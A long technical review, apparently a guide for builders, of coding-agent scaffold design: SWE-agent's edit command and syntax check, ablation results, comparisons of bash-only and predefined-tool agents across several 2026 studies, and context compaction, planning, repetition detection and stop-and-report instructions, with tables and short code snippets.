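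When the linter finds an error, the scaffold restores the file and returns the error, the code as the edit would have left it, and the original code. The developers tried leaving each one out. Without the error, the model might misdiagnose its mistake. Without the edited code, it repeated the same command more often. Without the original code, the model had to look several steps back for it, and sometimes based its next edit on the rejected version instead.

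The check also restricts the order in which the model can make edits. In a run on pvlib, a Python library for solar energy, the model deleted an argument from a function's first line while the body still used it. The scaffold rejected the edit because it left an undefined name. To remove the argument, the model would have had to remove its uses first, because the function was too long for one window. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and suggest weighing it against the errors a guardrail prevents.

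This design also assumes that every file is free of errors before the first edit. If a file already contains an undefined name, the version above would reject every edit that didn't remove it. The check covers only Python and only changes made through `edit`, so the model can bypass it with `sed`. It also accepts any valid code, including code that reads the month before the day.

In a bash-only scaffold, the prompt can include an instruction to run `python -m py_compile` on each file the model changes. This finds syntax errors but not undefined names, and it doesn't undo the edit.

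### What the interface added

GPT-4 Turbo solved 54 of the 300 SWE-bench Lite tasks (18.0 per cent) with SWE-agent and 33 (11.0 per cent) with the shell alone, under a spending limit of $4 a task. The solved tasks cost an average of $1.67 each with SWE-agent and $1.46 with the shell alone. These averages leave out failed runs, so they don't show which setup was cheaper overall.

SWE-agent's success rate is 7.0 percentage points higher than the shell-only agent's when both have a demonstration, which is the record of a solved task that the scaffold shows the model before the real one. The difference is 9.0 points when neither has one. The paper's introduction gives 10.7 points because it compares SWE-agent with a demonstration, at 18.0 per cent, to the shell-only agent without one, at 7.33 per cent. The demonstration raised the shell-only agent's score by 3.7 points and SWE-agent's by 1.7,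 from 16.3 per cent.

Yang and colleagues then changed one part of the interface at a time, a method called ablation. All these runs used GPT-4 Turbo on the same 300 tasks.

| Version of the interface | Solved | Tasks | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full interface | 18.0% | 54 | |
| No edit command | 10.3% | 31 | −7.7 |
| Edit command without the syntax check | 15.0% | 45 | −3.0 |
| Search results shown one by one | 12.0% | 36 | −6.0 |
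| No search commands | 15.7% | 47 | −2.3 |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% | 43 | −3.7 |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% | 38 | −5.3 |
| Full history | 15.0% | 45 | −3.0 |
| No demonstration | 16.3% | 49 | −1.7 |

The edit command mattered most. Without it, the agent solved two fewer tasks than an agent with only the plain shell, even though it still had the special viewer and search. Those two tools apparently helped little unless the model could also edit reliably.

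With one version of the search commands, the model solved 11 fewer tasks than with no search commands at all. This version showed matches one at a time, with commands for the next and previous match, much as the editors vim and VS Code do. A person using such a search stops at the first useful result, but the model tended to call `next` until it had seen every match, which could use up its budget or context window.

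So a poor special command can be worse than none, even when bash is still available. Anyone adding a command should test the scaffold without it as well as with other versions of it. If the developers had compared only their two search designs, the better one would have seemed to add six points, but it added 2.3 over plain `grep` and `find`.

### How often edits failed

Almost every edit went through one named command, so the developers could count edits automatically. They found, for example, that 156 of the solved runs on the full SWE-bench began by creating a file, editing it and running Python, usually to reproduce the reported bug. If the agent had used only bash, they would first have had to pick out the edits from among `sed` commands, redirected output and short scripts.

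Editing remained difficult even with the interface. On the full SWE-bench, 51.7 per cent of runs contained at least one edit that the syntax check rejected. Half of those runs had three or more rejected edits, and the worst had 33. An attempt to edit had a 90.5 per cent chance of eventually succeeding, but after one rejection the chance fell to 57.2 per cent. These last two percentages measure whether an edit was accepted, not whether the task was solved.

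One mistake may lead to the next, but the fall in the percentages doesn't establish this. Hard edits are more likely to fail on both the first and second attempts, so the edits that had already failed once were a harder group from the start. The ablation is better evidence that catching bad edits early helps, though it rests on a difference of nine tasks.

A rejected edit did not usually ruin the run either. Of the 286 solved runs, 113 contained at least one. The paper reports this share as 31.5 per cent, but 113 out of 286 is 39.5 per cent.

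Yang and colleagues also had another model, GPT-4o, sort the unsolved SWE-bench Lite runs by cause. It attributed 23.4 per cent to repeated failed edits and 52.0 per cent to repairs that were wrong or too narrow. Its labels agreed with the researchers' on 87 per cent of a validation set of only 15 runs. If the labels are right, a perfect editor would have removed the main obstacle in about a quarter of the failures.

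### How far the 2024 result reaches

The ablations used a single model. Claude 3 Opus solved 13.0 per cent of SWE-bench Lite in SWE-agent, which shows that the interface works with a second model. Without a shell-only score for Claude 3 Opus, it is unclear whether the interface helped that model.

The developers state that they had also tuned the interface for GPT-4 Turbo. Their tests on 37 development tasks suggest that this mattered. With old output collapsed and the model's sampling randomness set to zero, expanding the viewer from 100 to 200 lines cut GPT-4 Turbo's score from 15.1 to 10.8 per cent, but Claude 3 Opus's only from 8.1 to 7.1. With 200 lines, the full history and slightly more randomness, Claude 3 Opus scored 8.1 per cent again, equal to its best result. SWE-agent's 2024 documentation, *Agent Computer Interface (ACI)*, recommends 100 lines as the best size. That finding is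 about GPT-4 Turbo, so a builder using another model would have to test it again.

Some of the differences are also small. The 2.3-point difference for the search commands is seven tasks. That is more than the usual variation between runs, since the full interface solved between 52 and 56 tasks each time the developers ran it. But the six runs, which averaged 54 solved tasks, together solved 98 different tasks at least once.

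The choice of tasks adds further uncertainty. If each version had run on its own random sample of 300 tasks, the difference between two scores would have a standard error of about three points. Using the same tasks for both probably lowers it somewhat. The gains from the search commands and the demonstration are therefore too small to rely on, and the three-point gain from the syntax check is weak evidence at best. The edit command's 7.7-point gain is much harder to explain by chance.

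### Why the developers went back to bash

*The minimal AI software engineering agent*, the package description for the developers' bash-only scaffold mini-swe-agent, explains why they changed course. They write that they put a lot of emphasis on special interfaces in 2024, but that more capable models made much of this unnecessary within a year.

SWE-agent's prompts suggest what earlier models got wrong. They include reminders, partly in capital letters, to indent edits properly, and a warning that a failed command will fail again unless the model changes it. When a command succeeded but printed nothing, the scaffold had to report the success, because otherwise the model often ran more commands to check. A model that doesn't make these mistakes gains little from an interface designed to prevent them.

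The developers' other reasons have less to do with ability. A bash-only agent runs with any model and needs no extra packages in the sandbox, whereas SWE-agent's syntax check needs flake8. If a user wants the agent to do something new, such as opening a pull request (a proposal to merge a change into a project), the developers advise telling the model to work out how, instead of writing a command for it. They also recommend the simpler scaffold for training models, because a model trained on one scaffold's special commands may become too dependent on them.

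Research was another motive. SWE-bench explains that its creators originally wanted to compare models, which is the purpose of the bash-only leaderboard. Such a comparison works whether or not special commands would raise the scores, as long as no model has them.

The high bash-only scores support the claim that the commands are no longer necessary for repairing Python projects. The commands may still help, but testing that would require rerunning the ablations on a newer model. The closest available evidence is the 2026 comparison by Bin and colleagues, in which SWE-agent scored three points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the same 300 tasks.

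In the mini-SWE-agent FAQ, the developers still recommend SWE-agent to users who need specific tools or want to experiment with tools and ways of processing the history.

### What current products kept

Most of the ideas behind SWE-agent's commands are still in use, though few products still scroll through a file 100 lines at a time. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenCode all have named tools for reading, searching and editing files. OpenCode also drops old command output, which is similar to SWE-agent's collapsed history. In mini-SWE-agent, sample edits in the prompt provide some of the help that SWE-agent's commands gave the model.

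The edit command has changed the most. OpenHands used to publish its file editor and a built-in linter in a separate package, which it called an agent-computer interface. It archived the package in May 2026 and moved the editor, now named `str_replace_editor`, to its main development kit. The archive notice doesn't mention the linter. To use this type of editor, the model quotes the text to be changed and supplies a replacement. The model has to reproduce the old text exactly, but it doesn't need line numbers, which become wrong when an earlier edit adds or removes a line.

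Models don't always use these tools when they have them. In the blog post *How Foundational Models Became Superhuman in Bash*, a developer who regularly rebuilds his own scaffold describes agents using bash to read, edit and search even when they had dedicated tools. He removed every tool except bash and a viewer for media files, and reports that his agent completed about as many tasks as before. This is one developer's experience, but it fits the explanation that SWE-agent's developers gave for changing their approach.

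## Choosing between predefined tools and bash alone

Builders disagree about whether a scaffold should offer a model anything besides a shell. Those who favour predefined tools, including SWE-agent's developers in 2024, argue that tools prevent mistakes. A tool can check each edit, as SWE-agent's does, and can refuse to change a file the model hasn't read.

Predefined tools also allow new kinds of mistakes. *StateMirror* (2026) examines 80,036 SWE-agent runs and counts 9,595 confirmed "hallucinated" tool calls, roughly those that don't match the real workspace or the tool's rules. About half of them, 4,880, were editor commands that the scaffold rejected. A model without the special editor couldn't have made these mistakes, though someone who favours tools can count them as mistakes caught early.

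The opposite view is that a capable model needs only a shell. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) argues this for work on business platforms, where agents with a terminal and a file system matched or beat agents that clicked through web pages or called predefined tools. The paper's explanation is that code resembles what models saw most in training. The tasks were simple, though, and each needed only a few calls to one platform.

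A third group thinks the answer depends on the model and the task. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and no scaffold led consistently. OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 percentage points with one model and led by 14 with another.

If that is right, a builder needs to know why predefined tools help a particular model, because the fix for a failing bash-only agent depends on the reason. It could be the model's general ability, its skill with the shell, or the tools its developer used in training.

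### One script instead of many calls

Suppose the function `parse_date` appears in twelve files, including the test, and the model has to rename it. With separate tools for searching, reading and editing, it might need one search, twelve reads, twelve edits and a test run, or 26 calls. In bash it can write:

```
grep -rlw parse_date src/ test.py | xargs sed -i 's/\bparse_date\b/parse_day_first/g' && python test.py
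```

The search passes the file names straight to `sed`, so the files' contents never enter the model's history. But the command also changes every comment and message that contains the old name, and the model hasn't read any of them.

*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies this kind of combination in Python. In its framework, CodeAct, each action is Python code, and the model gets back the output or error message. The paper compares CodeAct with two formats that allow one tool call at a time, JSON and plain text.

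Each task in the first experiment required only one call, so code could not benefit from combining calls. Most models still did at least as well with code as with the other formats. The open models were especially bad at JSON. Llama 2 13B made the correct call 38.1 per cent of the time in Python and 8.5 per cent in JSON. The closed models handled JSON much better, and the researchers suspected that the companies had trained them on it.

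The second experiment used 82 tasks that typically require several tools. Code gave the highest success rate for 12 of the 17 models. GPT-4 Turbo solved 74.4 per cent of the tasks with code, 53.7 per cent with text and 52.4 per cent with JSON, and it averaged about two fewer turns with code.

The models in the CodeAct experiment could still call every predefined tool as a Python function. The result is therefore good evidence for letting a model combine operations. It provides little evidence about removing the tools, though it is often used to argue for giving a model only an interpreter.

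### The same scaffold with and without tools

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed the predefined tools in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*. They wrote a scaffold whose main loop stays the same while they change its other parts. The full version has eight workspace tools: `bash`, and one each for reading a file, writing a file, replacing text in a file, listing a folder, finding files by name, searching file contents, and fetching a web page.

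The bash-only version removes those seven tools. Both versions keep two helper tools, one for updating a plan and one for retrieving old output, because the researchers left planning and context management on for this comparison. The agent had a context window of 128,000 tokens and one attempt at each task, with a limit of 300 steps.

They tested Nvidia's Nemotron 3 with 30, 120 and 550 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and Mistral Medium 3.5, which has 128 billion. Each model was tested on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.1. Each cell below shows the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task.

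| Model | SWE-bench, tools | SWE-bench, bash only | Terminal-Bench, tools | Terminal-Bench, bash only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 30B | 25.2%, $0.09 | 10.2%, $0.03 | 13.5%, $0.14 | 3.4%, $0.02 |
| Nemotron 3 120B | 44.0%, $0.34 | 42.4%, $0.35 | 28.1%, $0.28 | 23.6%, $0.41 |
| Nemotron 3 550B | 65.8%, $2.33 | 69.4%, $1.11 | 44.9%, $2.43 | 50.6%, $1.70 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6%, $3.14 | 45.4%, $1.72 | 37.1%, $2.22 | 43.8%, $2.75 |

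Within the Nemotron family, the results are consistent with predefined tools helping the small model and hindering the large one. Without these tools, the 30B model solved 75 fewer SWE-bench tasks, the 120B model solved eight fewer, and the 550B model solved 18 more at less than half the cost.

Mistral doesn't fit that pattern. It is about as large as the 120B model and did slightly better than the 550B model with predefined tools, yet it solved 116 fewer SWE-bench tasks with bash alone. On Terminal-Bench it did better with bash alone, but only by six tasks. That might be chance, since only the 30B model's difference is statistically significant on that benchmark. On SWE-bench, every difference except the 120B model's is significant.

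Fan and colleagues ran the models on their own machines and estimated costs by multiplying the token counts by OpenRouter's input and output prices, without a separate price for cached text. A discount for cached text would probably shrink the 550B model's saving, because part of that saving comes from resending a shorter history. The researchers present bash-only as especially useful on command-line tasks, but the 550B model saved more on SWE-bench than on Terminal-Bench, and Mistral's Terminal-Bench runs became more expensive.

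A low average cost can also mean that the agent stopped without solving the task. Dividing the total cost by the number of solved tasks doesn't fix this. Each SWE-bench task that Mistral solved cost about $3.79 with bash and $4.58 with tools, so bash looks like better value even though it left 116 more tasks unsolved.

### Where the failed runs stopped

When it had only bash, the 30B model often called unavailable tools that it had learned to use in training, and the scaffold couldn't execute the calls. Such calls ended 66 per cent of its bash-only runs on Terminal-Bench, and the average run length fell from 71 turns to 15. On SWE-bench, 75.4 per cent of its bash-only runs ended without an edit, compared with 27.8 per cent when it had predefined tools.

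Some of this damage comes from the scaffold. It normally returns a failed tool call to the model as text, so that the model can try something else. An unknown tool name could get the same treatment:

```
if call.name != "bash":
    messages.append(f"There is no tool named {call.name}. "
                    "Use bash to read, search and edit files.")
    continue
```

Without this message, it's hard to know how many of the lost runs the model could have recovered. Adding it takes almost no work, so a bash-only scaffold that uses structured tool calls should include it. The right message format depends on the provider's API.

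Mistral also ran into trouble early in its SWE-bench runs. Without predefined tools, 32.8 per cent of its runs ended before it had edited a file, compared with 1.2 per cent with them. Among its unsolved runs, the share that never found the right file was 41.4 per cent without the tools and 16.0 per cent with them.

Among runs that reached an edit, the success rates with bash and with tools were much closer. By a rough calculation from the study's figures, Mistral solved the task in 67 per cent of those runs with bash and 69 per cent with tools, while the 30B model did so in about 40 per cent with bash and 35 per cent with tools. The tasks where a model reached an edit may have been easier, so this doesn't prove that it edits equally well both ways. But it suggests that botched `sed` commands were not the main problem.

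These counts depend on another model, GPT-5.5, which labelled the agents' steps by purpose. Fan and colleagues had three people label a sample of 200 runs, and the people agreed with GPT-5.5 about 94 per cent of the time.

With bash alone, the 550B model benefited from the freedom that CodeAct was designed to provide. It combined several operations into one command and needed about a third fewer calls on SWE-bench. But the 120B model's average SWE-bench run grew from 77 to 101 turns without predefined tools, which explains why removing them saved no money.

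### Weak shell skills or training on other tools

Fan and colleagues conclude that predefined tools help models that can't reliably write the bash commands they need. Their results for the 30B model support a narrower claim. A model that calls a missing file reader has failed to account for the tool's absence, but it may still be able to use `cat`.

Mistral's results are harder to explain. With every tool available, it used bash for 71.9 per cent of its actions on the workspace in Terminal-Bench, compared with 40.4 per cent in SWE-bench. It did at least as well on Terminal-Bench with bash alone, so it isn't generally bad at using a shell. It might still be bad at navigating a large repository with one, or it might have learned in training to do that work with other tools. The reported failures fit both explanations.

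Other research shows that training on particular tools can have this effect. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026), a study of general tool use, renamed tools and measured how often a model still called the old names. The rate was between 1.6 and 7.9 per cent for the untrained model, depending on the tool, and between 16 and 38 per cent after 200 steps of fine-tuning on examples. The fine-tuned model still got more answers right than the untrained one.

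The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar dependence in coding agents. Training on runs from one scaffold improved performance in that scaffold but carried over only weakly to others. For instance, training on OpenHands runs helped little in SWE-agent, while training on SWE-agent runs helped moderately in OpenHands.

Part of the problem is the format of the calls. The team tested whether models could write calls exactly as five different scaffolds require, without asking them to solve the tasks. GLM-4.7 scored 100 per cent in one scaffold and zero in another, and GPT-5.2 ranged from 14 to 84 per cent. Qwen3-Coder-Next, whose developers wrote the test, ranged from 83 to 98 per cent.

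They credit the variety in the model's training, which included runs from six scaffolds and many call formats. The SWE-bench Verified score rose when they increased the number of formats but kept the amount of data the same. A developer can therefore train away much of a model's dependence on a particular interface, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to use an unfamiliar one.

A developer can also accept the dependence and ship the model and its tools together. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026), a second model revised the tools and hooks (programs the scaffold runs automatically at certain points) while the first learned to use them. Removing these additions after training lowered the agent's performance by up to 7.7 percentage points. Some of that drop may come from removing tools that would help any model, so it is at most an upper estimate of the effect of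 the model having grown used to them.

I think training history is the more likely explanation for the 30B model, but it remains an open question for Mistral. A researcher could test this fairly easily by rerunning the bash-only condition with an error message for unknown tools, then fine-tuning the model on a modest number of bash-only runs. If performance recovered quickly, that would suggest training history was the cause.

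### What else changed along with the tools

Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the two conditions in their study differ in more than the list of tools. With the full set of tools, the scaffold tracks which files the model has read, refuses edits to unread ones, and runs a linter after changes to Python files. It does none of this for changes made through bash. The model can also run several of the reading and searching tools at once, but only one bash command at a time.

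The instructions changed too, and the bash-only version is slightly contradictory. Both the instructions and the tool description say that every interaction with the code goes through bash. But the rules for using tools still describe bash as being for "tests, lint, git status/diff", which was appropriate when there were other tools for reading and editing. A model that follows this rule literally has no approved way to change a file. There is no evidence that this caused Mistral's missing edits, but it could have.

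Most of these differences favour the version with tools. The 550B model did better with bash even without the automatic checks, which makes its result more convincing. The same differences may explain part of the loss for the 30B model and Mistral, and the loss might be smaller if a builder fixed the instructions and kept the linter.

The study compares all seven tools with none of them, so it can't show whether Mistral needed all seven or only bash and an editor. It also didn't include any leading closed model.

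### What happens with closed models

The Qwen team ran two Anthropic models from late 2025 and five open models in both SWE-agent and the bash-only mini-SWE-agent. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved on SWE-bench Verified and on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set with longer tasks.

| Model | Verified, SWE-agent | Verified, mini-SWE-agent | Pro, SWE-agent | Pro, mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
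| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.2 | 77.8 | 51.6 | 50.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.0 | 68.4 | 50.5 | 43.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.2 | 67.2 | 46.0 | 32.4 |
| GLM-4.7 | 74.2 | 70.4 | 45.1 | 39.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 74.8 | 70.4 | 40.8 | 39.1 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 73.2 | 70.8 | 47.3 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 70.6 | 71.1 | 42.7 | 38.7 |

Opus 4.5 scored almost the same in both scaffolds, while Sonnet 4.5 lost more than seven points on each set without the special commands. On SWE-bench Pro, every model did worse in mini-SWE-agent, and DeepSeek-V3.2 lost nearly 14 points. So a bash-only agent can do about as well as one with predefined tools on the easier benchmark but worse on harder tasks. Because these comparisons are between whole scaffolds, the tools may not account for all of the difference.

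The two Claude models did better on command-line tasks with a raw terminal than in scaffolds with predefined tools. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Sonnet 4.5 solved 51.7 per cent of tasks with the raw terminal in Terminus 2 and 41.6 per cent with the predefined tools in Claude Code, even though Anthropic develops both the model and Claude Code.

Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) provide the most direct evidence on newer closed models in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI, three times per task, on 100 SWE-bench tasks and 93 tasks that require a computed result. Each agent had its usual tools, a restricted set, or a single tool that runs Python and bash in a persistent session.

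The condition names are a little misleading. The "bash_only" condition removes the editing tools but keeps Claude Code's tools for reading and searching. The single code tool, which does everything through a script or command, is closer to a bash-only scaffold.

Success rates differed by less than three percentage points between conditions in each comparison, but costs differed more. On SWE-bench, GPT-5.5 was 19.9 per cent cheaper with the code tool than with its usual tools. With the code tool, it combined operations and printed less text. It was 4.8 per cent more expensive than with its usual tools in the "bash_only" condition, which removed the editing tools without offering a better way to combine operations.

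Claude, by contrast, cost 14.4 per cent more to run on SWE-bench with the code tool, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. It wrote about 40 per cent more output tokens, apparently because it had to wrap each edit in a script. Much of the extra cost came from tasks it didn't solve. On tasks it solved in all three conditions, the code tool raised the cost by only 4.1 per cent.

On the computation tasks, which involve little editing of existing code, Claude cost 24.6 per cent less with the code tool than in the "bash_only" condition, the cheaper of the two alternatives. For GPT-5.5 the saving was 6.7 per cent, which could be due to chance. Yang, Yu and Desell could not switch off Codex's patching tool, so they told the model not to use it. The Codex results therefore depend on the model following that instruction, which it mostly did.

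This, together with the very high bash-only scores on SWE-bench Verified, suggests that the strongest closed models can work without predefined tools and that the choice mainly affects cost. The evidence is weaker for long tasks. The models in the table lost the most on those, and nobody has published a clean test with a current closed model.

### A way to decide

A builder can settle some of this before running anything.

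1. If someone has to approve or check edits separately from other commands, include an edit tool regardless of its effect on the score. The model can still bypass it through bash, so the tool is a convenience for the reviewer and not a barrier.
2. Find out which tools and call format the developer trained the model on. If the documentation names one scaffold, start with an interface like it. If it lists several, including a bash-only one, as Qwen's does, start with bash.
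3. If the training is unknown, start a leading closed model with bash alone. For a small or mid-sized open model that has to repair code in repositories, start with bash and tools for reading, searching and editing.
4. If most of the work consists of installing, configuring or processing things, lean towards bash. Very small models are the exception.
5. Test the starting choice against the alternative on real tasks. If the results are close, keep the smaller interface, because there is less to maintain.

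The pilot can begin with ten bash-only runs on ten typical tasks. The builder should read the transcripts and count calls to missing tools and runs that end without an edit. This finds serious problems sooner than comparing scores. If two-thirds of runs ended on calls to missing tools, as with the 30B model, five runs would include at least one such ending more than 99 per cent of the time. If runs ended without an edit as often as Mistral's did, ten runs would include at least one about 98 per cent of the time.

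If these problems appear, it is worth first fixing the error message and any contradictory instructions, then running the ten tasks again. If the problems go away, the model probably didn't need the predefined tools.

A reasonable start for the comparison is 20 tasks, each run three times in each version. These 120 runs would cost about $290 at the averages for Mistral in Fan and colleagues' SWE-bench runs. The first step is to average the three runs for each task in each version, as Yang, Yu and Desell do. If the agent solves a task in all three runs with tools but in only one with bash, the difference for that task is two-thirds. The result is the average of these differences across all tasks. The same method works for cost, provided the failed runs are included.

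Both versions should use the same model, limits, history rules, task prompt and automatic checks. To keep the checks the same, the linter should run on every changed file after each step, however the model changed it. A builder who wants to test the interface alone should use tools that only repackage common shell actions, as *The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026) does. If several hosts offer the model, it also helps to use only one, as *Harness or Model?* (2026) does, because hosts may serve differently compressed copies.

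Twenty tasks are enough to detect a very large drop in performance, but not a difference of three or four points. If the predefined tools perform clearly better than bash alone, it makes sense to test a third version with bash and only an edit tool before keeping the whole set. That version may keep most of the improvement and would leave one tool to maintain instead of seven.

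## Deciding what else the scaffold should do

Predefined tools change the actions a model can take. A builder can also add parts that manage the run by shortening the history, keeping a plan, or interrupting a model that repeats itself. The minimal loop has none of these parts. Fan and colleagues, who compared bash with predefined tools, also varied context management and planning in the same scaffold, so their results show fairly directly what each contributes.

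### Shortening the history

The way to free space in the context window with the least computation is to replace old command output with a one-line note, as SWE-agent does. The model can rerun the command if it needs the text again. The scaffold can also save the original and give the model a tool to fetch it, which Fan and colleagues call recall. Summarising the older steps instead takes an extra model call.

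Fan and colleagues' full procedure combines all of these, with two thresholds:

```
def manage(history, window):
    if tokens(history) < 0.60 * window:
        return history
    opening, middle, recent = split(history)
    for item in middle:
        if is_long_output(item):
            save(item)
            item.text = note_with_length_and_id(item)
    if tokens(opening + middle + recent) >= 0.85 * window:
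        middle = summarise_oldest(middle)
    return opening + middle + recent
```

The scaffold never changes the opening prompt or the most recent steps, which may fill 30 per cent of the window. With a window of 128,000 tokens, it starts dropping output at about 77,000 tokens and summarises only if the history still exceeds about 109,000. The summary follows fixed headings, such as the goal, the files touched, the errors met and the next step. At 1,000 new tokens a step, a run would reach the lower threshold after about 75 steps.

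The researchers compared four versions of context management with a baseline that had none, where a run ended if it outgrew the context window. The table shows the average gain in percentage points across the four versions and four models.

| Context window | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 35.7 | 9.5 |
| 64,000 tokens | 15.9 | 7.5 |
| 96,000 tokens | 5.5 | 4.8 |
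| 128,000 tokens | 2.7 | 2.8 |

Most of the gain came from runs that would otherwise have overflowed. On SWE-bench, 78.7 per cent of unmanaged runs overflowed the smallest window and 8.7 per cent overflowed the largest, while no managed run overflowed either. The gain also varied by model. With a 128,000-token window, the 550B Nemotron model, which tended to take more steps, gained between 5 and 8 points on SWE-bench, while Mistral's score changed by about one point or less. A builder can therefore learn more from counting overflows in real runs than from the size of the window.

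Recall had no measurable benefit. Adding it to a scaffold that already dropped old output raised the score in 15 comparisons, lowered it in 14 and left it unchanged in three. In more than half of the settings that offered recall, the models never used it. With a 128,000-token window, they averaged 0.007 calls per task. The highest use was more than four calls per task, by the 30B model on Terminal-Bench with the smallest window, and that model scored 3.4 points lower there than it did without recall. Rerunning a command apparently works well enough instead, at least when the files are still there.

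The four versions had similar success rates, and the two-threshold procedure was the cheapest on average because dropping output often made a summary unnecessary. However, the study's cost estimates leave out the discount for cached text, and a scaffold loses part of that discount each time it edits the history.

Nguyen, Cho and colleagues (2026) designed the method in *CliffCompaction* to limit that loss. New input cost five to six times as much as cached input for the models they used, so their scaffold leaves the history unchanged until it reaches a limit, then shortens it in one pass. The scaffold removes command outputs longer than 500 characters, truncates the model's earlier reasoning, and reduces each call to its name and main arguments. It keeps the task and the latest steps whole. On the next pass, it discards the block it shortened last time, so it never shortens the same text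 twice.

The researchers argue that a plausible summary can do harm because the model treats it as complete and doesn't reread the files. They tested this on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by replacing the summaries in Terminus 2 with their rules. With the open model Kimi K2.6 and a limit of 16,000 tokens, the rules solved 61.4 per cent of tasks at $0.19 each, compared with 55.5 per cent at $0.26 for the summaries. The full history gave 59.2 per cent at $0.40. The difference in success between the rules and the full history is within the variation between runs, but the rules cost about half as much. Lowering the limit to 8,000 tokens reduced success to 50 per cent.

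Researchers have also trained models to manage their own history. *CompactionRL* (2026) includes the summaries in training because success depends on their quality. *AutoCompact* (2026) trains a model to request a summary when it finishes a stage of the work, before the window fills up. When the scaffold ignored those requests, the trained model solved fewer tasks. A builder could give any model a command to request a summary, but the results for recall suggest that an untrained model might not use it.

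A small scaffold can leave all this out if its runs fit in the context window. If they overflow, fixed rules that drop long output are the best first addition, because they need no extra model call and the model can recover most of the dropped content from disk. The scaffold should still save the complete record separately for anyone who reviews the run.

### Keeping a plan

In Fan and colleagues' scaffold, planning consists of a to-do list and a tool for updating it. The first step includes a reminder to write the list before doing anything else. To change the list, the model resends all of it, with exactly one item marked as in progress. The scaffold attaches the current list to each call but doesn't store old copies in the history. A bash-only scaffold could do much the same by attaching the contents of a plan file.

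The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved and the average cost per task with a window of 128,000 tokens.

| Model | Without a plan | With a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 30B | 13.6%, $0.02 | 25.2%, $0.09 |
| Nemotron 3 120B | 46.6%, $0.25 | 44.0%, $0.34 |
| Nemotron 3 550B | 67.8%, $3.31 | 65.8%, $2.33 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 69.0%, $4.65 | 68.6%, $3.14 |

Planning raised the 30B model's score by 11.6 points, the only statistically significant change in success. It cut the cost of the two strongest models by about 30 per cent, though they succeeded slightly less often.

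These effects have different causes. Without a plan, half of the 30B model's runs ended within five steps, and 68.6 per cent ended without an edit. With a plan, the median run lasted 40 steps, and only 27.8 per cent of runs ended without an edit. The stronger models already made an edit in nearly every run but then kept checking their work. A plan cut the 550B model's median run from 108 steps to 74, mostly because the model did less checking after an edit.

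Some of those checks may have been useful. The 550B model solved ten fewer tasks with a plan, which could be chance or could be because it stopped earlier. On Terminal-Bench, the saving ranged from about 4 per cent for the 550B model to about 40 per cent for Mistral. The 120B model gained nothing from planning on SWE-bench and cost more, so planning isn't a safe default for a mid-sized model. These results come from a single prompt and update tool, and a different one might work better or worse.

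### Interrupting a model that repeats itself

A model can repeat a failing command until it runs out of steps. Fan and colleagues' scaffold counts consecutive calls to the same tool with identical arguments. After five such calls, it adds a reminder to the model's input. If the calls are failing, the reminder is to read the error and try something different. If they are succeeding, the reminder is to move on, because the model already has the result. The scaffold gives each reminder only once per streak and ends the run after eight identical failures. Actions that the permission rules refuse don't count as failures.

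The detector was on in every condition, so the study doesn't measure its effect. Running the detector takes almost no compute, but an agent can easily evade it by accident. One extra space in a bash command starts a new count, and so does alternating between two failing commands.

A check for repeated calls can also interrupt useful work. A model waiting for a long build may run `tail build.log` several times, and in Terminus 2 it would send empty keystrokes to look at the screen again. Each identical call may return something new. A builder could avoid most of these false alarms by comparing outputs as well as calls, and by allowing more repetitions while a background process is running.

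### Stopping to report a difficulty

A scaffold can also influence when the model pauses. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) tested two versions of a Codex-based agent that differed in one instruction. The baseline instruction was to continue until the task was complete. The other was to continue only while the model could proceed confidently, and to stop and report any problem or ambiguity. Nobody answered the reports; a script resumed the same conversation with a reminder of the goal and a suggestion to reread the task description if necessary.

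The main test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. Its score rewards finishing levels in few actions compared with human players. Rodionov also tested two agents designed for these games. One was the stop-and-report agent with a scripted rule that restarted a level after "game over". The other was a more specialised agent from his earlier work. This agent also organised its records by level and attempt, and had to keep a written description of how the game worked.

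The table shows scores in per cent, with token use in brackets, in millions of output-equivalent tokens. Six tokens of new input or 60 of cached input count as one token of output.

| Model and reasoning effort | Baseline | Stop and report | With scripted reset | Specialised agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6 (9.4) | 34.9 (14.2) | 45.9 (42.2) | 53.2 (64.1) |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 50.5 (16.1) | 52.4 (20.2) | 61.4 (45.5) | 71.1 (63.6) |
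| GPT-5.6 Sol, xhigh | 70.8 (16.3) | 77.3 (16.6) | 84.6 (18.4) | 92.2 (27.0) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 89.6 (15.3) | 91.0 (18.0) | 93.3 (18.9) | 97.9 (26.3) |

The single instruction raised the mean score by 1.37 to 7.29 points and the cost by 2 to 52 per cent. It also helped in seven of eight comparisons on AGI Maze, a set of text-based mazes. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, its effect ranged from a loss of 1.50 points to a gain of 2.25. That benchmark has 89 tasks, so two points is about two tasks, and these results give little reason to add the instruction to a terminal agent.

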